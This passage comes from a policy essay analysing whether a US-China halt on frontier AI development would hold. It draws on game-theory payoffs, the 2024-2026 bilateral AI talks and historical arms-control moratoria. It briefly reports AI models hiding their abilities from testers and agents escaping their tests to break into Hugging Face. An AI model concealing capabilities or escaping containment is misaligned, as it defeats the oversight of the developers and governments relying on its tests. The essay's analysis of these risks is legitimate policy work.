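Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and 0.5 is each state's chance of winning if both make the same choice. B measures how much speed a state gains by giving up safety. With σ at 0.1, racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 57 per cent at a 3 per cent risk, and to 82 per cent at a 15 per cent risk. In this model, a larger risk therefore makes victory more dangerous but also makes it easier to overtake a rival that pauses.

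### Three stages of development

The example below applies the formulas to three stages of AI development, with σ at 0.1 throughout. The values are illustrative. Roussel and colleagues also use 0.1 for σ, 1 for W and 15 per cent for the risk from racing, loosely basing the last figure on surveys of AI researchers. The W of 0.2 and the 3 per cent risk are invented.

| Stage | W | Risk from racing | A mutual pause is stable if C is at least | Mutual racing is also stable until C reaches |
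|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small advantage, small danger | 0.2 | 3% | any positive value (the formula gives −0.14) | 0.13 |
| Large advantage, small danger | 1 | 3% | 3.32 | 4.66 |
| Large advantage, large danger | 1 | 15% | 1.59 | 8.86 |

Two governments that consider a catastrophe 2.5 times as bad as a safe victory is good will both pause while the winner's advantage is small. Once they expect the winner to take everything but still see little danger, a pause is no longer stable and they race. When the danger becomes plain, a pause is possible again, although each government needs to be about 61 per cent confident that the other will keep to it.

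The hardest stage is therefore when states can see the advantage but not yet the danger. A trigger may well fire at this stage. A test of cyber skills or automated research directly shows a government what a model could do for it. Evidence that the model might escape is harder to obtain, especially if it can hide its abilities from the people testing it. An agreement that relied on shared danger would be weakest before inspectors could demonstrate that danger convincingly.

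When they could, the mutual pause would become easier to sustain, but racing would remain a second stable outcome until C reached about 8.9. States that had begun to race in the middle stage might not stop, even if they all wished they had never started. A halt that survived the middle stage would have a much better chance than one the parties tried to revive afterwards.

The exact figures deserve little weight. *Against racing to AGI* gives the same warning about its own payoff tables, where only the order of the outcomes matters. The finding that the middle stage is hardest is more reliable, because it follows from the prize growing before the danger does. If the states came to see the prize and the danger at the same time, they could skip that stage.

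Roussel and colleagues also make an assumption that favours restraint. In their model, a state that pauses can still win, but more safely, and two equal rivals that both pause each keep an even chance of winning. If W is 1, a mutual pause is worth 0.5 to each. In the hardest stage, with C at 2.5, a defector would get about 0.514, so a penalty worth 2 per cent of a safe victory would be enough to deter defection.

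A halt with no agreed end might give neither side anything. A defector facing a rival that had truly stopped could then expect 0.895, compared with 0 for complying. The value of C needed to make restraint stable would rise from 3.32 to about 32 at a 3 per cent risk, and from 1.59 to about 5.7 at 15 per cent. The new value at 15 per cent matches the simpler crossover, where a catastrophe must be about 5.7 times as bad as victory is good. States would have more reason to keep a halt that set out how development could safely resume, and who would share in the results, than one that looked permanent.

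Uncertainty helps the parties hold back, because a state unsure how to reach superintelligence gains less from a reckless sprint. If σ doubles to 0.2 in the stage where the advantage and the danger are both large, a mutual pause becomes stable at 0.76 instead of 1.59, and racing stops being stable at about 2.2 instead of 8.9. A trigger firing may have the opposite effect. An official finding that AI had reached a dangerous level would also show governments that superintelligence was within reach, and might make them more confident that a sprint would succeed.

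### Objections to the shared-risk reply

The states may disagree about the danger. Suppose both consider catastrophe nine times as bad as victory is good, but one puts the probability of catastrophe at 20 per cent and the other at 5 per cent. Only the less worried state wants to cheat, but the other can see this and may race as a result. Whether the halt holds therefore depends on the less worried state, and averaging the two estimates would be misleading. Roussel and colleagues leave such differences out of their model.

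Experts disagree too. Conitzer describes an October 2026 event where a working group tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. Some members wanted better protection against cyberattacks, while others wanted a deep understanding of how to make advanced AI serve human interests. He concluded that they were imagining very different results, from a more powerful version of existing AI to a system whose reasoning people could not follow at all. Governments advised by such experts could, in good faith, reach very different estimates of the risk.

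Each state may also think itself more careful than its rival. Tan calls the resulting incentive a "saviour premium". In the earlier example, going first was better by 70. If a state thinks its own AI has an 80 per cent chance of staying under control and its rival's has a 70 per cent chance, the advantage rises to 170. If the loss from catastrophe is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the advantage rises to 1,070, so a worse catastrophe gives such a state a stronger reason to race.

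A partial answer is that the premium exists only if the rival would otherwise build the AI, so a state loses that reason to race once it trusts the rival to stop. The parties also don't need to agree on the probability of losing control, as long as each puts its own risk above its own crossover. Joint tests might persuade each of them that its risk is that high without settling the wider argument. The tests would do less to persuade a government convinced that its own engineers had solved the problem, because its estimate of the risk at home might be below the crossover even if it thought its rival reckless.

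A laggard may race even when both states agree about the danger. Suppose the leader would have an 88 per cent chance of winning if both paused, σ is 0.1, racing carries a 15 per cent risk and C is 2.5. Racing alone would raise the laggard's chance from 12 to 38 per cent, and in Roussel and colleagues' model that is enough to make it race. The leader prefers to pause even if the laggard races. The laggard would pause only if C were at least 3.56, compared with 1.59 for equal rivals.

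Tan expects something similar near the end of a verified race. Inspections would first calm both sides by showing that neither was close to AGI. Later, a lagging state might learn from them that it was about to lose, and it could deploy an unsafe system in desperation.

A halt at a fixed capability threshold partly addresses this by letting the laggard catch up to the permitted level before anyone goes further. As the gap closed, the laggard would have less reason to gamble, but the leader would have more reason to cheat because it could no longer count on winning after a pause.

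Reducing the prize would help with both. In the example of the desperate laggard, cutting W from 1 to 0.7 would make it pause. Tan proposes sharing the benefits through a "windfall clause", a promise by the winner to hand over part of what it gains. Under his formulas, the follower would need a share of about 49 per cent with the milder catastrophe in the earlier example. But such a promise would be hard to enforce against a winner with a decisive strategic advantage. Sharing would be more credible if it began before anyone had won, for instance through joint access to permitted models.

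Progress in safety could also undo the halt. If researchers cut the risk posed by racing from 15 to 3 per cent while the winner still took everything, the necessary value of C would rise again from 1.59 to 3.32. The two governments in the three-stage example would be back in the stage where they raced. This could happen if a research programme succeeded during the pause, or if the governments mistakenly believed that it had.

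The shared-risk argument does not fully resolve this, because it depends on the danger. If the safety progress were real, a breakout would do less harm because fewer attempts would end in catastrophe, but the loser would still face domination. The parties could agree at the outset on what evidence of safety would end the halt, so that better safety led to a joint decision to resume instead of tempting one party to break out alone. They would also have to shrink the winner's advantage by then, because making the AI safe while leaving that advantage intact would return them to the ordinary arms race.

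In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state chooses only once, and the race ends when either state builds superintelligence. In practice, governments would reconsider as the technology advanced. Roussel and colleagues suggest that a state might pause until further safety work was worth less to it than getting ahead of its rival. Repeated play made the rivalry worse in Root's RAND model, but adding existential and other risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

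The loser of a real race might also keep trying to build its own superintelligence, a possibility the August post considers in a reply to a reader. If the loser's uncontrolled AI could still cause a catastrophe, mutual restraint would become the only stable outcome when the danger was high enough. But more states might be able to make the attempt, and Roussel and colleagues expect that more competitors would leave fewer situations in which a pause was rational. A halt between Washington and Beijing could then fail because of a third country that never signed it.

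## Judging whether governments believe the danger is shared

A government that doesn't expect to lose control of its AI won't hold back to avoid that danger, however large it really is. A government that does expect this may still race if it thinks its rival is unworried and will keep going. Anyone judging whether a halt between the United States and China would hold therefore needs to know how seriously each government takes the danger, and how seriously it believes the other does. Their talks on AI since 2023 offer some evidence on both points.

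### Ranking the evidence

Outsiders have to infer leaders' beliefs from what they say and do. The evidence runs from weak to strong:

- **Speeches.** A leader can warn about runaway AI at no cost, and it makes his country look responsible whether or not he is worried.
- **Expert statements.** Scientists can describe the danger more exactly, but they don't decide policy. Their warnings are evidence about a government only if its leaders listen to them.
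- **Agreed texts.** Each government has accepted the same words, and the other can hold it to them later. It may have accepted them because they required no sacrifice.
- **Costly restraint.** A government that delays a model it wants, or admits foreign inspectors, gives up something that an unworried government would keep.

An action is good evidence of worry if a worried government is much more likely to take it than an unworried one. Suppose an American analyst initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Chinese leaders seriously fear losing control of their own AI. The table uses invented figures to show how the analyst would revise that estimate with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability after new evidence.

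| What the analyst sees | Chance of seeing it if leaders are worried | Chance if they aren't | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A speech calling for human control of AI | 95% | 85% | 32% |
| Public warnings from leading scientists | 60% | 40% | 39% |
| An agreed text without enforcement | 60% | 30% | 46% |
| Costly restraint | 40% | 5% | 77% |

For the speech, the calculation is (0.3 × 0.95)/(0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.85), or about 32 per cent. The estimate hardly moves because leaders would probably give the speech in either case. If the analyst looks for costly restraint and finds none, the estimate falls only from 30 to about 21 per cent, because even a worried government might not have acted yet.

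### Fear of a rival, of misuse and of one's own AI

The kind of danger leaders fear also matters. Fear of a rival's AI makes complying while the rival cheats seem worse, so it can push a state to break a halt first. Fear of misuse by criminals or terrorists gives a state reason to keep powerful models from the public and guard them against theft, but the state could still train one for its own use. Only fear of its own AI directly lowers a state's reward for defecting, because a government that expects a forbidden model to escape expects to gain less from building it.

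US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the current talks, has shown how fear of another country's AI can justify racing. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him blaming Chinese models for any AI-based attack and saying the best defence is for American laboratories "to continue at the frontier". He overlooks that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which gives Washington a reason to fear its own laboratories.

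### Geneva and Peru in 2024

The United States and China first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023, at Woodside in California. The Los Angeles Times reports that Xi Jinping and his foreign minister seemed serious there about setting up an emergency channel. A large American delegation went to Geneva the following year with high hopes, but four people who attended said the Chinese delegates dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic. They soon turned the conversation to export controls, which Beijing saw as another attempt to hold China back. This seems to be the American side's account, and Chinese delegates might describe the meeting differently.

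Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave the newspaper two explanations. He said Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He also thought Chinese officials found loss of control abstract because it had little to do with how AI was spreading through their economy. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubted that China was either uninterested in AGI or ignorant of its risks. He thought it had fallen behind unintentionally.

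These explanations have different consequences for a halt. If Chinese officials didn't believe in the danger, a convincing demonstration might change their minds. If they suspected a trap, they could accept the demonstration and still wonder why the leading country wanted everyone to stop. A capability threshold partly eases that suspicion, since China could catch up to the permitted level before anyone went further. If the officials understood the danger and played it down to get a better deal, the United States might have to offer a concession, perhaps on chips.

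The idea of runaway AI was familiar in Beijing. Chinese scientists and a former vice foreign minister had signed the Beijing red lines on self-improvement and deception that same year. This gives Remler some support, although the signatories weren't speaking for the government.

At a meeting in Peru in November 2024, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, describes a narrower agreement, that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Under that version, a state could still use AI to detect missiles or advise commanders.

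Sullivan called the agreement "a breaking of the seal", and it showed that the two governments could agree on something about AI. But they probably gave up little by signing on, because few leaders would want to hand the decision to start a nuclear war to AI. The agreement limited only how armed forces use AI, so developers were still free to train whatever they liked. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found them uninterested.

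### The alarm over Mythos

The Trump administration's attitude changed after Anthropic released its Mythos model in April 2026. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the model's unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks had increased high-level concern in both countries. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over Mythos had prompted quiet discussions, before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, about an emergency channel. After the summit, the governments agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety but had announced few details by July.

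The change was quick. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, said in May that US policymakers offered almost no support for formal talks with China on governing AI. They saw the race as winner-take-all and wanted to accelerate.

People could find Mythos alarming without fearing that its developer would lose control of it. It could break into government databases, banks and healthcare systems, so a government might worry about a rival or a criminal using it. Remler described a different reaction among Chinese technologists, many of whom were impressed "to the point of despair". Some leaders of Chinese laboratories had said they might never catch up because they lacked computing power. A government that shared their despair might try harder to get chips without becoming more willing to stop.

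Governments can also want talks for competitive reasons. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, told an audience in July that dialogue helps the United States see where Chinese AI is going and understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Officials' attendance at a meeting on shared risks is therefore poor evidence that they think the risks are shared.

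### The September dialogue and incident channel

The first session of the renewed dialogue took place in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States. Bessent said the governments had agreed on a formal channel, including a hotline. According to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), he hoped it would lead to a consensus on the main risks, such as agents that escape control. Concern about escaping agents is closer to a government's fear of its own systems than any earlier reaction to Mythos was, though he might have been thinking of Chinese agents.

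Beijing was slower to confirm the arrangement. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported on 24 September that the commerce ministry had confirmed a first AI dialogue within the trade consultations. Yicai's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman declined to confirm the hotline that same day and referred a reporter to the responsible department. Two days later, after Xi's state visit to Washington, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

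The White House announced the same two measures. But Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

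Specialists interviewed by VOA suggested what the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected alerts when an autonomous agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks. Reports of research accidents are more useful than reports of attacks for judging whether a halt would hold, because a government that reports such an accident admits that its own developers lost control.

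The channel might also prevent an accident from starting a conflict. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would convince the other that the intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack.

A working hotline could slightly weaken governments' restraint by making accidents with their own AI less frightening. If it reduced the harm of a catastrophe from nine times the benefit of victory to eight times, the risk at which cheating stops being worthwhile would rise from 10 to about 11 per cent. Alerts about real accidents would probably strengthen restraint by more than this, by persuading leaders that the danger was greater than they had thought.

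### The Shenzhen meeting

Bessent set out his hopes for the next meeting in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanges on testing could eventually help the parties to a halt agreement decide together whether its trigger had fired.

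On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that the new rules covered chips in foreign data centres, where Chinese companies rent computing power.

In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to guard against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to the translation in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This remark takes up one sentence in China's official account of the meeting and comes after Taiwan, trade and law enforcement. According to the same account, Trump named superintelligence, his administration's term for AI, as an area for more cooperation, alongside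 farm products and energy.

Xi's sentence is broad enough to cover an AI that escapes its developers, a weapon that fires without orders and a criminal's runaway agent. He did not say that China's own models might escape, or that China would give up anything to prevent it. The sentence is therefore weak evidence that China believes the danger is shared, the belief that would keep a government from breaking a halt agreement. It differs from the Chinese position reported from Geneva because China's leader was now treating human control as something the two governments should protect together.

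The next day, Bessent announced a more specific result, saying the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. According to the Czech report, the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no specific limits on military systems, and it is unclear whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve a whole operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has publicly explained how the rule would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

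Strictly following a rule that a person must be in charge of every attack could be a sacrifice for China's military, which wants AI partly to make decisions faster than its opponents. But the rule would apply only once a model was in service, so a state could follow it and still train a model that its developers couldn't contain.

Trump also said he and Xi both wanted moderate regulation for safety, but he rejected rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". A long halt on frontier training would probably cost more than he was prepared to accept. On the same trip he described a similar problem with nuclear weapons. He said that Xi agreed with the idea of limiting them, but that it was very hard for anyone to offer to give up half of 4,000 warheads, according to UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*.

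The governments had set the next session of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Whether the session took place or produced anything remains unconfirmed. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the two sides discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Common rules of that kind would at least place some burden on each country's own companies.

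The dispute over chips continued on 1 December, when China's commerce ministry accused Washington of using the new restrictions to suppress Chinese AI (Global Times, *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*). Trump and Xi were due to meet again later that month at the G20 summit in Miami (WPXI, *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*).

### Two readings of Mythos

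Supporters of a halt can take encouragement from the response to Mythos. Years of warnings about runaway AI had produced little beyond the nuclear understanding, but within weeks of the model's release, an administration committed to racing was looking for a way to talk to Beijing. By November, the two presidents were discussing AI in person. On this reading, states take the danger seriously once they can see a capability for themselves, and the event that triggers a halt could have the same effect.

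Critics can reply that Mythos led to a hotline but no restraint. Neither government agreed to limit training, and the United States tightened its chip controls during the talks. Bessent said after Shenzhen that America "must stay ahead" and that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition.

The second reading fits the record better. The alarm was mostly about what an attacker could do with such a model, and that fear is compatible with building a better one. Mythos alone also doesn't explain the talks. By September, OpenAI's agents had escaped their tests, and trade relations had been improving for months. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve AI discussions. That confidence might disappear under a halt once China caught up to the permitted level.

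Still, Mythos did not test whether a halt would hold, because there was no agreement for it to trigger. It does show how slowly the two governments work without an existing agreement. The announcement of an incident channel came about five months after the model's release, and the details were still missing two months later. If AI research were speeding up, a halt negotiated only after an alarming test would probably come too late.

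### What each side thinks the other believes

Chinese and American officials could each come to fear their own AI and still doubt that the other side's fear is sincere. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the Los Angeles Times that people in the American AI community find it hard to believe China isn't focused on AGI. Some wonder whether China's stated focus on applications hides a secret AGI programme. They would probably also discount a Chinese speech about keeping AI under human control.

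American warnings are just as hard for Beijing to interpret. The chip restrictions that accompany them could reflect a desire to win as well as a fear of dangerous AI, which supports the suspicion that the warnings are a trap. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He argues that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

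In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, the closest any government has come so far to restraint that involves a real sacrifice. But officials were worried about a weakness that others might exploit, so the suspension is better evidence that they feared misuse than that they feared losing control of the models.

The incident channel could eventually provide stronger evidence than Xi's sentence in Shenzhen or Bessent's account of the military understanding. Triolo says that both governments would first have to make their leading AI companies report serious incidents at home, and then agree on when to notify each other. A government that reported an escape by one of its own models would reveal what the model could do and how poorly its developers had contained it, so an unworried government would be tempted to keep quiet. A rival could therefore take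 even one honest alert as a sign of concern, especially if the sender then delayed its next model.

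## What states did when a moratorium met a strategic opportunity

Governments have often had to decide whether to keep a limit on weapons after it became inconvenient. Japan abandoned one such limit in the 1930s, the Soviet Union abandoned two during the Cold War, and the United States abandoned one in 2002. These agreements restricted the parties from the start instead of waiting for a capability trigger, but they show what governments did when they saw something to gain by leaving.

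Not all of these governments cheated. Japan and the United States left their treaties lawfully, after giving the required notice. The Soviet Union secretly violated the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, a binding treaty, but broke only a public promise when it resumed nuclear testing in 1961.

These cases are a biased sample because people remember them for the failure of restraint. They can show how a moratorium breaks down, but not how often that happens. The nuclear powers' restraint in testing since the 1990s partly offsets this bias, but one success can't establish how often moratoriums fail either.

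### An informal halt to nuclear testing

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conducted 231 atmospheric nuclear tests between 1953 and 1958, and fear of the fallout grew around the world. At the end of March 1958, the Soviet government announced that it was halting its tests (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer to work out how to monitor a ban. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. They didn't settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when an inspection was necessary.

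On 22 August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for one year from the start of treaty negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. He said in his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* that suspending tests was not a measure of disarmament and would matter only if it led to larger agreements. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all hurried to finish tests in September and October. The Soviet Union was still testing after the talks opened on 31 October, as Eisenhower (1958) complained in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*.

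The moratorium that followed had no signed text and no inspectors. In August 1959, the United States and Britain extended their suspension of tests to the end of the year, and Time reported that the Soviet Union made a promise the next day. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atom Tests* quotes the Soviet statement, which said the government would not resume tests unless the Western powers did.

The American promise soon became weaker than the Soviet one. On 29 December, Eisenhower (1959) declared in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the suspension would end two days later and that the United States considered itself free to resume testing. He promised only to announce any resumption in advance, and said that weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue. France, which had not joined the suspension, exploded its first bomb in February 1960,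 so Moscow could argue that a Western power was already testing.

The negotiators nearly reached a treaty that spring, but they still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of a moratorium on small underground tests. On 1 May, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, ending hope of an agreement at that month's Paris summit. Throughout the existing test moratorium, both the Pentagon and the Soviet military pressed for a return to testing.

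### Soviet preparations and the Tsar Bomba

On 10 July 1961, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev summoned his nuclear scientists to the Kremlin and told them that testing would resume in the autumn. Andrei Sakharov, a leading bomb designer, said that more tests were unnecessary, and Khrushchev angrily told him to leave politics to the politicians. Khrushchev was much more pleased by a proposal for a 100-megaton bomb, equal to 100 million tonnes of TNT. The historian Alex Wellerstein describes the meeting in *An unearthly spectacle* (2021).

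American analysts dated the Soviet decision to resume testing a little too late. The U.S. Intelligence Board's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), a secret estimate of 7 September, put it "probably in late July". It also said that workers had been preparing the test sites for many months as a contingency, which the Soviet promise did not forbid. An inspector who saw the work could not have told whether Khrushchev intended to test first or only wanted to be ready if the Americans did.

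Moscow announced on 30 August that it would resume nuclear testing. According to the US State Department, Washington learned of the announcement beforehand through intelligence channels, in time to start drafting a reply. The tests began two days after the announcement. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in Time's *The Atom* that the Soviets had been preparing during much of the time that the Americans were negotiating in good faith. Time put the combined force of the series at more than 110 megatons.

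Almost half of that came from one explosion. On 30 October, a Soviet bomber dropped the device later known as the Tsar Bomba over the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. At 50 megatons, it was more than 3,300 times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. Sakharov had halved its designed yield by replacing uranium with lead, which also greatly reduced the fallout.

His team had developed and built it in only four months, with the help of earlier work. They reused the enormous casing of a bomb that the government had cancelled in the 1950s and kept in storage. They also drew on a more efficient type of hydrogen bomb that Soviet scientists had tested in February 1958, before the moratorium. Three years without test explosions had slowed warhead development, but the designers, factories and old parts were still there.

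### What the Soviet Union gained

President Kennedy authorised underground tests on 5 September 1961, and they began in the middle of the month. They were small because the Atomic Energy Commission had only small tests ready. Larger American tests in the atmosphere did not begin until the following April, almost eight months after the Soviet series began. The two countries together tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

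In his address of 2 March 1962, published by the White House as *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), Kennedy said the autumn tests had not given the Soviet Union nuclear superiority, but its laboratories could use the data for two or three years of further work. He warned that another series might then produce a serious advantage if the West stood still. The Soviet Union had by then carried out 30 tests of about a megaton or more, compared with 20 by the United States before the moratorium. An expert panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had also found that the Soviets were catching up, according to Time's *The Atom Decision to Test*.

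Kennedy vowed never again to offer a moratorium without inspections. He also rejected keeping American preparations permanently ready during a new one, arguing that a free society could not keep its best scientists working on an experiment that might never happen. He was defending an unpopular decision and had reason to stress the difficulty, but the delay of almost eight months supports him. A secretive government that orders its laboratories to stay ready can gain from a moratorium even before breaking it.

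The Tsar Bomba had little military use. Kennedy noted that Soviet missiles did not appear able to carry such a heavy warhead. Wellerstein explains that blast damage grows much more slowly than explosive force. A ten-megaton bomb might do moderate damage up to 9.4 miles away, and a 100-megaton bomb up to 20.3 miles. The White House publicly called such weapons unnecessary, but American officials privately asked their laboratories how soon they could build one. In March 1963, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara set a formal requirement for a very powerful bomb.

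Under the Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, the three powers stopped testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which ended much of that competition. They could not agree on inspections for a complete ban, so they went on testing underground.

### Berlin and the timing of the breakout

Wellerstein calls the crisis over West Berlin "the real instigator" of the Soviet decision. Khrushchev thought Kennedy weak and wanted to look tough. He was also trying to hide Soviet weakness. The United States had many times more nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union had deployed hardly any missiles that could reach America.

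The U.S. Intelligence Board gave more weight to military needs. It thought missile defence work was probably the most urgent reason to test, though it agreed that Western firmness over Berlin had almost certainly played a major part in the timing. It also thought newly developed weapons were very unlikely to be ready within the next few months. The two explanations are compatible, since the military's wish to test had been growing since 1958 and the crisis gave Khrushchev a political reason to act on it.

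Fear of American cheating explains the Soviet resumption of testing less well. In the spring, Soviet leaders probably expected the United States to resume first and take the blame. By July or August, they could see that it had not decided to resume, and they went ahead with their own tests anyway. They wanted military data and a show of strength, but neither Wellerstein nor the Intelligence Board suggests that they expected the tests to give a decisive strategic advantage.

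### Japan leaves the naval treaties

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited Japan's battleship fleet to 60 per cent of the tonnage allowed to the United States or Britain, and a treaty signed in London in 1930 extended the limits to smaller warships. Many Japanese officers thought they needed 70 per cent to defeat an American fleet that had crossed the Pacific, and they resented the lower status the ratio implied. In December 1934, Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would end the Washington treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

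Japan's navy had already begun to design the Yamato, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, when the treaty limit was 35,000. Its planners hoped that the United States would not match such ships because they would be too wide for the Panama Canal. Workers laid down the Yamato in November 1937 behind screens that hid its size. Rivals had two years' warning that Japan was leaving the treaty, but they did not know what it would build.

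By late 1941, Japan's navy had reached the ratio it sought, about 70 per cent of the American tonnage. But Congress had responded with larger and larger building programmes, including one in 1940 that expanded the fleet by about 70 per cent, and Japanese planners expected their ratio to fall to about 30 per cent by 1944. The expected decline was one reason Japan's leaders chose to attack in 1941 rather than wait, along with the war in China and the American oil embargo.

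### A secret biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty, signed it, and then expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people at its height. Its scientists worked on plague, anthrax and smallpox, and tried to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

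In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a weapons accident, but the West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, almost 20 years after the Soviet Union had promised not to have one.

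Scientists had told Soviet officials that genetic engineering would make new kinds of weapon possible, and the officials apparently suspected that the United States was cheating too. The United States had in fact ended its offensive programme in 1969 and did not restart it, but with no inspectors on either side, it could not easily prove this.

The Soviet Union obtained new weapons but no visible strategic benefit, because it could not use a secret arsenal to deter an opponent who didn't know about it. This case is still the most worrying for anyone drafting an AI agreement, because the cheating lasted so long and its discovery depended so heavily on an accident and a defector.

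### American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 not to build nationwide defences against long-range missiles. A state with a good defence might think it could strike first and survive the retaliation, so each limited its interceptors to two sites, and later to one.

By the late 1990s, Americans were more worried about missiles from countries such as North Korea. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited the defence that Congress wanted and some of the tests needed to develop it. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001, and the United States left the treaty in June 2002. The withdrawal was lawful and followed years of open debate and research, so it could not have surprised any rival.

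The US Army installed its first interceptors in Alaska in 2004. The United States later had 44 in Alaska and California, which might stop a small attack but not the hundreds of missiles that Russia could launch. Russia abandoned START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, the day after the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty took effect. It also developed new weapons to get around missile defences, including the Poseidon torpedo. The United States gained some protection against North Korea but no lasting advantage over Russia.

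### The testing moratoria since the 1990s

The Soviet Union last tested a nuclear weapon in 1990 and the United States in September 1992. Britain, France and China had also stopped by 1996, when the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that 179 states are now parties. But the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 specific countries ratify it, and nine of them, including the United States and China, have not. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The largest nuclear powers therefore still rely mainly on voluntary restraint, as they did in 1958.

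That restraint has lasted about ten times as long. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017, but none of the five older nuclear powers openly followed them. Lendon (2026) reported in *Good news* that on 14 January 2026 the world surpassed its previous longest period since 1945 without a known nuclear test.

By late 2025, the moratorium on nuclear testing was under strain. In October, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to begin testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and a week later President Vladimir Putin told the Russian military to prepare for tests. TRT World's *Russia and China alarmed by US resumption of nuclear testing* reports that Beijing urged Washington to keep to its moratorium.

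Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said in February 2026 that the United States was ready to match alleged small, secret nuclear tests by China and Russia. *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) reports that he attributed a magnitude 2.75 tremor, recorded in Kazakhstan on 22 June 2020, to a Chinese explosion muffled by a large underground cavity. China called the allegation an outright lie, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies found no conclusive evidence of a test. The organisation that monitors the test-ban treaty had also detected nothing consistent with one, but said it could observe only explosions equal to at least 500 tonnes of TNT.

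At the end of August 2026, UN officials were still warning against resuming nuclear tests, and despite Trump's order no major power had openly carried out a nuclear explosion. The moratorium has therefore held for explosions large enough to detect, but nobody outside the governments concerned can be sure about smaller ones.

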